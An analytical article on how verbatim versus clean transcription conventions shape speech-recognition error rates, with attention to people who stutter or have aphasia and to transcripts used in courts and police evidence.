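The names of the settings don't always show what they remove. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) defines the newer model's clean style as one without disfluencies, which would exclude repetitions and false starts. In the company's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), published the same day, the clean style removes only "fillers". The model card also has a sample output with the words "they they kind of". The company doesn't give the sample's setting, so either the sample is verbatim or the clean style keeps some repetitions.

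Cohere released Transcribe 2 on December 7, 2026, with a choice of "verbatim or clean transcripts". Its launch summary does not specify the default or the kinds of words that the clean style removes. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, released in October, takes the style from an instruction in the prompt. TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026) lists the choices as verbatim and "written-style", which could cover anything from number formatting to rewritten grammar.

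VoxParse's *Verbatim vs. Polished Transcription* describes a smaller service that produces "polished" transcripts by default. The company recommends verbatim transcripts for training speech models and for legal review, which it says needs exact wording instead of paraphrase. This implies that a polished transcript may be edited and not just clean.

| Product | Default | What the cleaner style removes |
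|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Verbatim | Fillers, repeats and false starts |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | Verbatim | Fillers, repeats and false starts |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Readable | Fillers and other disfluencies |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Not stated in the model card | "Disfluencies" or "fillers", depending on the page |
| Cohere Transcribe 2 | Not stated in the launch summary | Not stated in the launch summary |
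| Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe | Set by the prompt | Not defined in TrustList's summary |
| VoxParse | Polished | Possibly wording as well as disfluencies |

### Which setting produced the score

The error rate of a recognizer with a transcription-style setting is hard to interpret unless the setting is reported. Bhandari and colleagues report it for Reverb, which they tested on Rev's podcasts. Its WER was 7.99% in verbatim mode against the verbatim reference and 7.06% in non-verbatim mode against the non-verbatim reference. Whisper large-v3 scored 10.67% and 11.37% against the same references. Part of Reverb's lead comes from matching the style of each reference, which Whisper could not do because it has no such setting. Rev's own transcribers also wrote the references.

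Microsoft AI reports an average WER of 5.2% for MAI-Transcribe-2 on FLEURS, a multilingual test, without saying whether the transcripts are verbatim or clean. This probably matters little for FLEURS, because its speakers read sentences aloud. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) gives 4.5% for the next model, with notes on how the company calculated the average. Microsoft left out Serbian because some recognizers write it in Cyrillic script and others in Latin, but the notes don't mention any adjustment for verbatim or clean output.

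Microsoft also reports that MAI-Transcribe-2.5 ranks first on a leaderboard of unscripted conversations in 21 languages, again without saying which style setting it used. The gap between AMI's verbatim and clean transcripts suggests that the setting could matter much more on such recordings.

In its summary, Cohere calls Transcribe 2 the most accurate open-weight model on the Open ASR Leaderboard but likewise doesn't name a style. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives its average WER as 4.39%, down from 6.26% for the model Cohere released in March. The leaderboard's references mix styles, so neither setting would suit all of them. These averages may also not be comparable with the March ranking, where Cohere's entry had 5.42%.

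Human ratings can also depend on style. Cohere had annotators compare its March model with other recognizers and asked them to choose transcripts based on whether they were verbatim, preserved the meaning, got names right and contained no invented text. A recognizer with clean output could lose some of those comparisons even if it had recognized every word.

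## Speakers who stutter or have aphasia

The choice between a verbatim and a clean reference affects only a few words in every hundred for most speakers, but it can affect far more for people who stutter or have aphasia. If a fifth of the words someone says are repetitions and fragments, a perfect verbatim output has a WER of 25% against a clean reference.

Stuttering interrupts the flow of speech and affects about 1% of people. Its forms, as listed in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), include repeated sounds ("p-p-pop"), repeated words, stretched sounds ("mmmmmom") and blocks (breaks in speech that may be silent). Aphasia is a loss of language ability, usually after a stroke or other brain injury. People with non-fluent aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases, while those with fluent aphasia speak more easily but may use the wrong words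 or sounds. People who stutter usually know which word is coming, so a transcriber can often recover the intended sentence by deleting the repetitions. In aphasia, the speaker may never reach the intended word, and a transcriber writing a clean version may have to guess it.

A person who stutters may want repetitions left out of a dictated text message, but a speech therapist wants to see them because they show how severe the stutter is and which words cause trouble. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 therapists. The adults who stutter generally rated clean transcripts as more useful, while the therapists preferred verbatim ones for assessment, documentation and planning. *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech* (2023) describes the same split in earlier research, in which users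 of voice assistants and dictation preferred to see only their intended words.

The survey team also reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech. About 59% of those on speech recognition aimed for clean transcripts, but most didn't acknowledge the choice, and the reviewers often had to infer it from the data or the application. A therapist who relies on such a paper could end up with a recognizer developed to delete the disfluencies the therapist needs.

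For speakers who stutter, deleting fillers before scoring removes little of the difference between verbatim and clean-verbatim transcripts. Lea and colleagues had annotators mark the disfluencies in recordings of short commands and messages from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. Part-word repetitions occurred in 58.6% of the recordings, and interjections such as "um" in only 2.8%.

### Eleven recognizers and two references

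In their separate benchmark, Toyin and colleagues ran 11 openly available recognizers on 3,430 recordings from FluencyBank, a collection of English interviews with people who stutter. Each recording has a verbatim and a clean reference. The researchers removed punctuation and capitalization before scoring but kept fillers and repetitions.

The table gives each recognizer's WER, with its rank in brackets. Autoregressive recognizers predict each piece of text partly from the text they have already output. Those trained with CTC (connectionist temporal classification) rely more directly on the sound.

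| Recognizer | Design | Clean reference | Verbatim reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Autoregressive | 13.85% (1) | 21.95% (2) |
| Whisper large-v3 | Autoregressive | 16.13% (2) | 25.01% (3) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | Autoregressive | 23.84% (3) | 28.30% (6) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | CTC | 25.60% (4) | 25.49% (4) |
| NVIDIA CTC | CTC | 27.43% (5) | 17.20% (1) |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | CTC | 30.75% (6) | 28.10% (5) |
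| Wav2Vec2 Large | CTC | 34.26% (7) | 34.75% (8) |
| HuBERT Large | CTC | 39.00% (8) | 34.73% (7) |
| SpeechBrain Streaming | CTC | 47.08% (9) | 42.81% (9) |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | Autoregressive | 72.60% (10) | 62.13% (10) |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | CTC with attention | 72.76% (11) | 66.04% (11) |

Only two recognizers move by more than one place, so the ranking is more stable than the paper's emphasis on "rank instability" suggests. But one of them is NVIDIA's CTC model, the recognizer a therapist would want. It is almost 14 points behind Canary on the clean references but almost 5 points ahead on the verbatim ones.

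Neither model is reliable when someone stutters heavily. One speaker, trying to say "I had therapy", repeated the start of "therapy" several times. Canary transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", which has a WER of 200% against the clean reference. The CTC model produced "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi". Canary turned the fragments into real words, which a reader could easily mistake for what the speaker said.

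Some of the CTC model's errors are only differences in spelling. Where a speaker broke off the first attempt at "bureaucratic", the verbatim reference has "bur" and the model's output has "bu". The scorer counts this as a substitution, although a fragment has no standard spelling and a therapist would learn much the same from either version.

### Why some recognizers drop repetitions

Toyin and colleagues had predicted that autoregressive models would do better on clean references and CTC models on verbatim ones. If x is the audio and y₁, y₂, y₃ are successive pieces of text, an autoregressive model calculates the probability of a transcript as

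P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The model generates each new piece of text based on the audio and the text so far. After "I had the", another "the" is unlikely in ordinary writing, so the model may leave it out even if the speaker said it.

A CTC model assigns a symbol to each short slice of audio, with a blank as one of the options. If a₁, a₂, a₃ are those symbols, then

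P(a | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x) × P(a₃ | x) × …

The recognizer then merges identical neighbouring symbols and removes the blanks to get the text. It chooses each slice's symbol independently of the symbols it chose for the others, so the first "the" doesn't make a second less likely.

The best evidence for this account comes from two NVIDIA models, Transducer and CTC. The Transducer, which uses its earlier output, is 3.6 points better than the CTC model on clean references but 11.1 points worse on verbatim ones. Toyin and colleagues conclude that the way a model is trained can bias its style "regardless of the type of transcription used for training".

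That is too strong. FastConformer and Wav2Vec2 are also CTC models, and each model's two scores are almost equal. SpeechBrain's Transformer is autoregressive, yet its WER is 10 points lower on the verbatim references. Part of that difference may arise because the verbatim references are longer. NVIDIA's models aren't a fully controlled comparison either. Toyin and colleagues say the models "mostly" share training data, but Canary-1B-v2 is multilingual and also translates, so it must have learned from other material too.

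Training transcripts can also override the effect of a model's design. CrisperWhisper is autoregressive, like the original Whisper, but it outputs many more disfluencies because it was trained on verbatim transcripts. The design probably gives a model a tendency to keep or drop disfluencies, which matters most when the training transcripts mix styles. A therapist choosing a recognizer would do better to test its output than to rely on its type.

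### What "verbatim" means for a stutter

Whisper was slightly better at verbatim transcription in the one earlier study that Toyin and colleagues found with both kinds of reference, whereas in their own test large-v3 was 9 points worse at it. In that earlier study, *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts. On the stuttered clips, large-v3 had an average WER of 42.0% against the clean references and 41.4% against the verbatim ones, while the older large-v2 had 48.9% and 43.5%.

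The clips are much shorter than most recordings, which makes them harder to recognize. Even fluent clips had a WER of about 23%. But the verbatim references also seem to follow different rules. FluencyBank's references include fragments such as "tw" before "twenty". In one of Sridhar and Wu's clips, the speaker repeats the first sound of "just" several times, but their verbatim transcript is "so just".

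For that clip, Whisper large-v2 output "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and large-v3 output "so just". Sridhar and Wu consider the large-v2 output more faithful and the change a loss for people who stutter. But if the "verbatim" reference is "so just", transcribing the stutter counts as an error. The large-v2 output then has one substitution in two words (a 50% word error rate) if the scorer keeps the hyphens, or five insertions (250%) if the scorer replaces them with spaces.

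People also disagree about what they hear. The clips come from SEP-28k, a collection in which three annotators labelled each clip for types of stuttering. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.62 for repeated words but 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for stretched sounds. Sridhar, who transcribed the clips, changed the labels on about a quarter of them. Many of the original annotators' mistakes were ordinary hesitations, such as a long "ummmm" from someone thinking, labelled as stutters.

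Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, tried to improve on this by writing annotation guidelines with people who stutter. Their annotators still disagreed. In one clip, two annotators heard two attempts at the first sound of "add", but one then heard the word once and the other heard it twice. In another clip, a speaker seemed to repeat "how" and stretch its first sound. An annotator who stutters judged this to be a block, comparing the speaker to someone bumping repeatedly into a jammed door. Some of these judgements change only the label, but others change the words in the verbatim reference and therefore the error rate.

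The guidelines let a program produce both verbatim and clean-verbatim versions from one transcript. An annotator puts the repeated part in brackets and adds a code for its type, as in "I [pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare dinner". Removing the brackets, their contents and the code gives the clean-verbatim version, "I prepare dinner". Removing only the brackets and the code gives the verbatim version, "I pr-pr-pr-prepare dinner". If more datasets had such transcripts, researchers could report scores against both versions without paying for a second transcription.

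Some output is wrong under any transcription convention. Sridhar and Wu counted hallucinations, in which Whisper outputs words unrelated to the audio. Large-v2 hallucinated on 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. For large-v3, the rates were 2.9% and 0.9%. When one speaker stuttered on "earth", large-v3 output "oink" six times. A reader could take this as mockery, but WER treats each "oink" like any other wrong word.

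### Aphasia under three conventions

Choi and colleagues studied how the choice of reference transcript affects recognizers' scores on speakers with aphasia. They used almost nine hours of AphasiaBank interviews with 18 speakers with fluent aphasia, 12 with non-fluent aphasia and a control group of 29 without aphasia. Rev's transcribers wrote a verbatim, a non-verbatim and a legal reference for each interview. The researchers scored seven recognizer configurations: five from Rev, the original Whisper large-v3 and CrisperWhisper.

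Rev's second-generation recognizer in verbatim mode had a WER of 9.81% against the verbatim references, 10.46% against the legal ones and 17.38% against the non-verbatim ones. Insertions account for the increase, rising from 2.18% to 12.26%. Each of Rev's configurations had its lowest WER against references in the matching style. CrisperWhisper, despite its verbatim training, had a higher WER against the verbatim references (29.67%) than against the legal ones (26.20%).

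The choice of reference also changes how unequal a recognizer seems to be. These are the results for the same Rev recognizer in verbatim mode:

| Reference | Control | Fluent aphasia | Non-fluent aphasia | Gap, non-fluent minus control | Ratio, non-fluent to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 4.03% | 14.95% | 17.53% | 13.50 points | 4.3 |
| Legal | 5.71% | 13.92% | 19.60% | 13.89 points | 3.4 |
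| Non-verbatim | 8.76% | 26.06% | 30.44% | 21.68 points | 3.5 |

Choi and colleagues emphasize that the gap between the non-fluent and control groups' error rates is 60% larger with the non-verbatim reference. But the ratio of the two rates falls from 4.3 to 3.5, because the control group's rate more than doubles while the non-fluent group's rises by 74%. The non-verbatim reference therefore makes the recognizer look less fair if an audit reports the gap, but fairer if it reports the ratio. Both figures are correct, so an audit should give the error rates for each group.

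Part of the larger gap also comes from dividing the errors by fewer words. Judging by the published insertion and deletion rates, the non-verbatim references are about 10% shorter than the verbatim ones. Dividing the same errors by the verbatim word count would lower the overall WER from 17.38% to about 15.6%, so the shorter reference accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase from 9.81% to 17.38%. The effect is probably larger for speakers with aphasia, whose transcripts lose more words in cleaning.

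### The charge of epistemic injustice

Choi and colleagues argue that scoring everyone against a single convention is an epistemic injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced this term for a wrong done to people as knowers, and she distinguished two forms. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe someone less than they should because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or make others understand it, because society lacks the concepts. Her main example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no shared name for it. Society lacks such concepts because the people who need them have had too little part in creating shared ones.

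Choi and colleagues argue that several transcription conventions are legitimate, because professionals use them for a recognizable purpose and nobody designed them to favour a particular recognizer. Clinicians already have conventions, such as CHAT, that treat the disfluencies of aphasia as meaningful. Evaluators could use them, but most use clean references and report the result as "the" WER. Choi and colleagues call this practice "reference monism". In their view, it judges people with aphasia by a standard under which their speech cannot count as legitimate, and it persists although better standards exist.

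WER measures the recognizer, not the speaker. When a verbatim recognizer scores 30% against a clean reference, nobody has disbelieved the person with aphasia. The harm comes later, for example if a hospital buys the recognizer with the lower WER and its therapists then receive transcripts without the disfluencies. That harm can be serious, but to call it an injustice in Fricker's sense, Choi and colleagues need to show how benchmark scores affect the way speakers are treated.

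Tang and colleagues, who also cite Fricker, give a more direct example. Developers often remove silence from training recordings, and they can mistake a silent block for the end of speech. A recognizer trained this way may cut people off mid-block, so a rule that developers made without consulting people who stutter can keep them from finishing what they are saying.

It is also uncertain whether a clean standard goes against the speakers' wishes. In the 2026 survey, people who stutter generally preferred clean transcripts for everyday use, but the output people prefer isn't necessarily a good standard for scoring. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction, and accept that a captioning service may reasonably produce clean text. They also say a fully just evaluation would include conventions developed by or with the speakers concerned. Their own three conventions don't meet that condition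 because they all came from Rev's guidelines.

### Measuring the injustice

To put a number on the cost of enforcing one convention, Choi and colleagues define the Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID). For a group of speakers g, a recognizer's output h and an enforced convention p*, it is

EID(g) = average over utterances of [ WER(h, p*) − min over p of WER(h, p) ]

The second term is the output's lowest WER under any accepted convention. The difference is the extra error counted against the recognizer because evaluators required p*.

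With non-verbatim references enforced, the Rev recognizer's EID is 8.76 − 4.03 = 4.73 points for the control group and 30.44 − 17.53 = 12.91 points for speakers with non-fluent aphasia. Choi and colleagues treat the 8.18-point difference as the additional burden on the speakers with aphasia and as evidence of hermeneutical injustice.

This calculation averages WER over the group and then takes the lowest average, whereas the formula takes the lowest WER for each utterance and then averages. For example, a recognizer might score 40% on each of two equally long utterances against the enforced reference. If it scores 10% on the first and 30% on the second against the verbatim reference, and 30% and 10% against the legal reference, the formula gives an EID of 40 − 10 = 30 points, but the group calculation gives 40 − 20 = 20. The formula can never give the smaller value, so the published distances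 are probably too low. The difference between the groups could be too low or too high.

A more serious problem appears when the recognizer deletes disfluencies. The next table compares the two modes of Rev's second-generation recognizer. The last column is the EID for non-fluent aphasia minus the EID for the control group.

| Recognizer's mode | Enforced reference | Gap in WER | Difference in EID |
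|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Non-verbatim | 21.68 points | 8.18 points |
| Verbatim | Verbatim | 13.50 points | 0 |
| Non-verbatim | Non-verbatim | 10.72 points | 0 |
| Non-verbatim | Verbatim | 19.84 points | 9.12 points |

In the third row, the recognizer and the enforced reference both remove the disfluencies that Choi and colleagues want evaluators to respect. This is the situation they object to, yet the measure is zero. (With the formula, it would be zero only if the non-verbatim reference were the best match for every utterance.) The WER is still 10.72 points higher for speakers with non-fluent aphasia than for the control group. Rev's third-generation recognizer in non-verbatim mode also has a measure of zero, and the gap between the two groups is 13.84 points.

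The fourth row, where the enforced reference is the verbatim one that clinicians use, has the largest difference in EID. EID therefore measures a mismatch between the recognizer's style and the reference. Choi and colleagues' argument about clean references requires a reason to think that one convention is more just than another, and EID doesn't provide one. They reply that an EID of zero doesn't mean the injustice has disappeared, because the injustice lies in the choice of convention, but if so, EID can't test for it.

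Rev's involvement in the study may have favoured its own recognizers over Whisper, as in McNamara and colleagues' tests. Its transcribers wrote every reference, it built five of the seven configurations, and the first author did part of the work as an intern there. This possible bias matters less when comparing references, because the recognizer's output stays the same. The small number of speakers is a bigger weakness. Only 12 had non-fluent aphasia, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much the results depend on which people were sampled.

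### Reporting a range

Choi and colleagues' practical proposal doesn't depend on the philosophical argument. They suggest that evaluators report the lowest and highest WER across the accepted conventions, which they call the WER-Range, instead of a single WER. For Rev's second-generation verbatim mode, the WER-Range is 9.81% to 17.38%. The range is 4.73 points wide for the control group alone and 12.91 points wide for speakers with non-fluent aphasia, so the choice of reference matters much more for the second group.

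They prefer a range to an average because an average hides the difference between a recognizer's error rates on the two transcript styles. A recognizer with error rates of 10% and 14% has the same average as one with 5% and 19%, but the second is much better for someone who needs the style with the 5% error rate.

A range without labels can hide nearly as much. Rev's non-verbatim mode has a range of 9.04% to 16.18%, close to that of the verbatim mode, although one mode removes disfluencies and the other keeps them. A therapist couldn't tell from the ranges which mode to use. A narrow range also doesn't mean that a recognizer is good. CrisperWhisper has the narrowest range of the seven, at 4.45 points, but the highest error rates. A recognizer that output nothing would have an error rate of 100% against every reference, so its range would have zero width.

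Choi and colleagues also suggest labeling each score with its convention, such as "9.81% (verbatim), 10.46% (legal), 17.38% (non-verbatim)". This is better than the range because readers can pick the figure that fits their purpose. It also avoids a drawback of multireference scoring, which would accept an output whether or not it kept the disfluencies.

Evaluators need to pay for extra references only once per test set. Choi and colleagues propose transcribing 10% to 20% of the recordings under several conventions first, and the rest only if the scores differ widely. Evaluators who can't afford even that can still write "15% (non-verbatim)" instead of "15%".

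### What people who stutter ask for

Many people who stutter have a more basic complaint than transcript style, which is that devices cut them off before they finish speaking. Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter in the United States in 2022, and about 41% said voice assistants cut them off "always" or "often". In the 2026 survey, about 42% of the respondents who stutter didn't use voice-based AI tools at all, and those who did described the same problem. Benchmarks usually miss it because researchers have already cut the recordings into complete utterances.

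One person in Lea and colleagues' survey complained that when they dictated text messages, "all my disfluencies are written down," so the messages made no sense and had to be typed by hand. In response, the researchers adjusted when a consumer recognizer stops listening, tuned it on stuttered speech, and removed repeated words and other disfluencies from the finished text. For people with moderate to severe stutters, WER fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. This is a large benefit for dictation, but removing disfluencies would make the output worse for a therapist.

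Some people who stutter want their repetitions kept in certain situations. Tang and colleagues interviewed four people who had contributed recordings to their project. The interviewees wanted smooth text for voice commands, for messages, and with friends who already knew how they spoke. With strangers, some wanted captions that showed the stuttering, so that listeners would recognize it and know when it had ended. One recalled a job interview in which her stuttering had been mistaken for incompetence, and wished she had an accurate record as evidence. A clean transcript would have hidden her stutter from later readers, but it would also have removed that evidence.

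Sridhar and Wu similarly value verbatim transcripts because they give people who stutter a say in how a transcript represents them. This is an argument for letting speakers choose whether a recognizer writes out their repetitions, since always including or always deleting them would take that choice away.

Communities of people who stutter have also begun to make their own training data. *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes how members of StammerTalk, an online group of Chinese speakers who stutter, spent about a year recording one another. They took part mainly to help the community and meet other people who stutter, and they enjoyed talking about stuttering with someone who understood it. Annotators who don't stutter transcribed the recordings verbatim, and a researcher who stutters reviewed the transcripts. *Our Collective Voices*, a later paper on the same dataset,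 identifies the lack of authentic recordings as a major obstacle to better recognizers.

In the Speech Accessibility Project's *project partnering with aimpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025), AImpower.org reports that people who stutter want to use speech technology as effectively as fluent speakers do. Wu and several of her co-authors work for AImpower.org, so much of the evidence for verbatim transcripts comes from one organization and from people active in the stuttering community. The 2026 survey recruited respondents through therapists' networks, so it may have overrepresented people in treatment. None of these studies asked people with aphasia how they want their speech to appear in transcripts, although Choi and colleagues make the strongest claims for this group.

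## Transcripts used in courts, clinics and captions

In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before the trial. Lawyers can quote the transcript later if the witness's story changes, so the exact wording of an answer matters more than how smoothly it reads. The July 2025 version of DBF's guide gives "legal accuracy and record fidelity" as the reason for keeping a witness's every utterance, and readability as the reason for cleaning up everyone else's. Unlike the witness's answers, the lawyer's questions are not evidence, so little is lost by cutting "Okay. All right" from the start of one.

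Cleaning a question can make the answer harder to understand. In one of DBF's examples, the lawyer says "You said you were driving", breaks off, and asks whether the witness was driving with the sunroof open. The cleaned version keeps only the question about the sunroof, so it loses the lawyer's claim about the witness's earlier testimony. If the witness replied "I never said that", a reader of the cleaned version could not tell what the witness was denying.

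A single WER is little help in choosing a recognizer for this work. Suppose a lawyer and a witness each say 500 words, 25 of them disfluent. A reference that follows DBF's guide keeps the witness's disfluencies and omits the lawyer's, so it has 975 words. A perfect verbatim recognizer has 25 insertions and a perfect clean-verbatim one has 25 deletions, so both have a WER of 2.6%, but the clean-verbatim output is missing all the witness's disfluencies. The verbatim recognizer is the better choice because deleting the lawyer's disfluencies afterward is much easier than restoring the witness's.

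Heuser and colleagues rank differences of style by how badly each can misrepresent a speaker, with dialect grammar first, reduced forms such as "gonna" second and disfluencies such as "um" last. Under DBF's guide, transcribers preserve a witness's slang, but there is no specific rule for dialect grammar, so they have to recognize it and know to leave it alone.

### Court reporters and African American English

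Court reporters write the official record of a trial, and their certifying organizations require 95% or 98% accuracy. According to Vice, the certification tests cover speed, punctuation, spelling and specialist vocabulary in standard American English. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested 27 certified reporters in Philadelphia on African American English (AAE) instead. The reporters transcribed 83 everyday sentences and paraphrased them to show whether they had understood.

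In a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld report that 82.9% of the words in the transcripts were right. The 17.1% error rate is more than three times what a 95% standard allows. Only 59.5% of the sentences were accurate, and 31% of the transcriptions changed who did what, or when or where they did it. Criminal Legal News gives a range of 58.4% to 91.2% for individual reporters, so even the most accurate reporter fell short of the standard.

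Published figures for comprehension differ. Jones and Kalbfeld report that 77% of paraphrases were inaccurate, while Criminal Legal News gives a comprehension rate of 33%, which would mean a failure rate of 67%. By either figure, the court reporters misunderstood most of what they heard.

These results are mainly evidence that reporters misheard and misunderstood speakers, not that they preferred a cleaner style. A reporter who understands "she be working" and types "she's working" has applied the wrong convention, while one who can't paraphrase the sentence can't apply any convention correctly. The accuracy figures don't separate these two kinds of error. If a developer used court transcripts as references, either kind would lower the score of a recognizer that transcribed the dialect correctly.

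The experiment produced inaccurate transcripts, but Jones and colleagues describe the legal consequences only as potential. Reporters in a courtroom also hear each sentence in context and can sometimes ask a witness to repeat it, which might lower the error rate. But a witness may speak faster, or at the same time as a lawyer.

### Eight versions of one conversation

Trained transcribers can also disagree when they follow the same written convention. For the pilot phase of a collection of British conversation, eight professionals working for Cambridge University Press each transcribed the same four-minute recording of five people talking over a meal in a busy restaurant in north-east England. The transcribers had training in casual speech, but none shared the speakers' accent.

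The eight transcripts range from 656 to 883 words. If the shortest were the reference and the longest the hypothesis, the 227 extra words alone would make the WER at least 34.6%. The recording has 170 turns, and the transcribers all agree word for word on only five, the longest of which is "yeah it is". For 78 turns, no two versions are identical.

Heuser and colleagues cite this experiment and equate its omitted or additional speech with the difference between verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts. That fits a missing "ooh", but four of the eight transcripts lack the whole turn "don't get too excited", which no clean-verbatim rule would remove. Those four transcribers probably didn't hear it or couldn't make it out.

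Several of the differences would matter in a criminal case. One transcript has "that's what I said" where others have "that's what I was thinking". Another passage begins "he reckons", "it reckons" or "I reckons", depending on the transcriber. The transcribers' chance-corrected agreement about who was speaking was only 0.41, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even a tentative conclusion.

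No one knows exactly what the diners said, so the comparison can't show which transcriber was right. The transcribers might also have taken more care if they had thought someone's liberty depended on the result. But covert police recordings often have worse sound than this one, which someone made openly on a smartphone at the table.

### Police recordings

In England and Wales, police staff transcribe many recordings that later become evidence. In *Written evidence (POL0002)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, Harrington reports knowing of no national guidance on how they should do this. Some of their transcripts are verbatim and others are summaries. Outside experts also have no guidance on how much detail to include, so they may differ in how they treat repetitions and coughs.

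Harrington's own research shows how a recognizer can turn a disfluency into a false statement. A speaker said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the recognizer's output was "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." The speaker never mentioned a cookie, but the mistake is hard to spot because the output reads well. Against a verbatim reference, the output has two substitutions in eight words, a WER of 25%. NIST's 1997 rules would lower the WER to 12.5%. To avoid penalizing recognizers for unclear fragments, the rules accept any word that starts with the same letters as the cut-off one, so "cookie" would count as correct.

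The usual safeguard is to have a person check the machine's draft. Harrington's group at the University of York tested this by asking people to correct a recognizer's transcript. At one point the recognizer had transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement, and only 40% of the participants corrected it. People tend to hear what they have just read, which psychologists call priming, so a checker who starts from the draft is less independent than one who starts from the audio.

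Priming affects human transcripts too. Police once thought a recorded conversation was about quantities of drugs, but an independent expert's transcript showed that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym. In an Australian case, a police transcript of an unclear secret recording contained the phrase "at the start we made a pact". The defendant received a 30-year sentence for taking part in a joint criminal enterprise. The linguist Helen Fraser later examined the audio and concluded the "pact" phrase was phonetically implausible. The transcript probably misled the jury, although this doesn't prove the defendant was innocent.

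In a British case, the Court of Appeal overturned a conviction after two phoneticians disagreed with police officers about who was speaking in a recording. This is better evidence of actual harm than anything yet known about speech recognizers in court. In both cases, the problem was that people with a stake in the investigation had decided what the recording contained. Neither case depended on whether the transcript was verbatim or clean.

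### Machine transcripts before a judge

In *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan, whether a suspect had clearly asked for a lawyer depended on one word. American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but they may continue if the request is ambiguous. The government supplied a machine transcript of a police interview in which the suspect says "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard a question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?", according to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026). He ruled in June 2026 that the suspect had not clearly asked for a lawyer, and allowed the suspect's statements as evidence.

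The recognizer made one substitution in eight words. In an interview of 8,000 words, that error would add about 0.01 percentage points to the WER. "But" is wrong under every convention, so the error isn't a difference of style. It caused no documented harm. The transcript was only an aid to following the audio, and no court reporter had checked it.

The mistake would have helped the defendant. In *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, Patrice (2026) uses the case to mock how hard it is to ask for a lawyer correctly. The same kind of error could hurt a defendant if it turned a clear request for a lawyer into a question and nobody played the recording.

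A month later, the Court of Appeals of Indiana complained about the official transcript of a trial. According to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*, the case concerned a man who had sold drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. The transcript contained misspelled names and typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony. It also attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court and an objection to the bailiff.

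The court inferred from the types of error that generative AI might have helped to prepare the transcript. Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) argues that the reporter almost certainly used a speech recognizer for a first draft and failed to correct it. This explanation is likely, but neither account establishes what software the reporter used.

Ordinary WER would not count the most serious of these errors, attributing words to the wrong speaker. If a transcript gets every word of the closing argument right but attributes it to the judge, the WER is still 0%. A court choosing a recognizer would need a separate measure of how often the recognizer attributes words to the right person.

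### What the rules require

American courts have mostly relied on a person to certify the record. Judge Andrew Ballard, of an Ohio court that uses a recognizer for first drafts, told Court News Ohio, "Nothing is certified straight from AI." A draft bill in the Minnesota Legislature would define human oversight as active review, verification and certification by a court reporter or another qualified person. The draft defines an "official verbatim court record" only as the official transcript or recording, so it doesn't settle whether a witness's "um" belongs in the text. York's experiment also gives reason to doubt that review alone will catch errors that sound plausible.

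Federal rules on machine-generated evidence are less settled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules for federal trials, had published a draft rule, but in May 2026 it decided not to recommend the rule yet and revised it for further study. Under the revised draft, anyone who offers AI output without an expert witness would have to notify the other side and show that the method is reliable, which would ordinarily take an expert anyway.

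The draft applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and it is unclear whether a transcript of clear speech would. The draft might not have applied in the Michigan case, where the judge relied on the recording. A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts Act of 2026*, would set up a task force on speech recognition in the courts. Its duties would include recommending reforms that protect a litigant's right to an accurate record.

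A Texas lawsuit may decide whether parties there can use voice recognition instead of a stenographer to transcribe depositions. The trial court excluded a transcript that one party had made this way and barred further depositions by the same method. Martínez (2026), in *Texas Justices To Hear AI-Aided Deposition Transcript Fight*, reports that the state's highest court agreed to hear the dispute. This appears to be the same case as the Texas Court of Appeals' *In Re Patrick Hughey* (2025), in which Hughey argued that the trial court had abused its discretion by excluding the transcript. The Texas Supreme Court (2026) listed that case for oral argument.

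Slow transcripts can also do harm. In September 2024, Indiana began a two-year pilot for mental health appeals, using a system that produces a usable transcript within minutes. The Indiana Court Times (2025) reports that the first seven cases averaged about 31 days from the notice of appeal to the court's opinion. In 2023, similar appeals from Marion County averaged 143 days.

Waiting nearly four months less is a large benefit for someone held in a hospital against their will. The transcript doesn't account for all of the reduction, because the court expedited these appeals and six judges volunteered to hear them. Seven cases are too few to show how often a transcription error might affect the outcome.

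### Hesitation as a symptom

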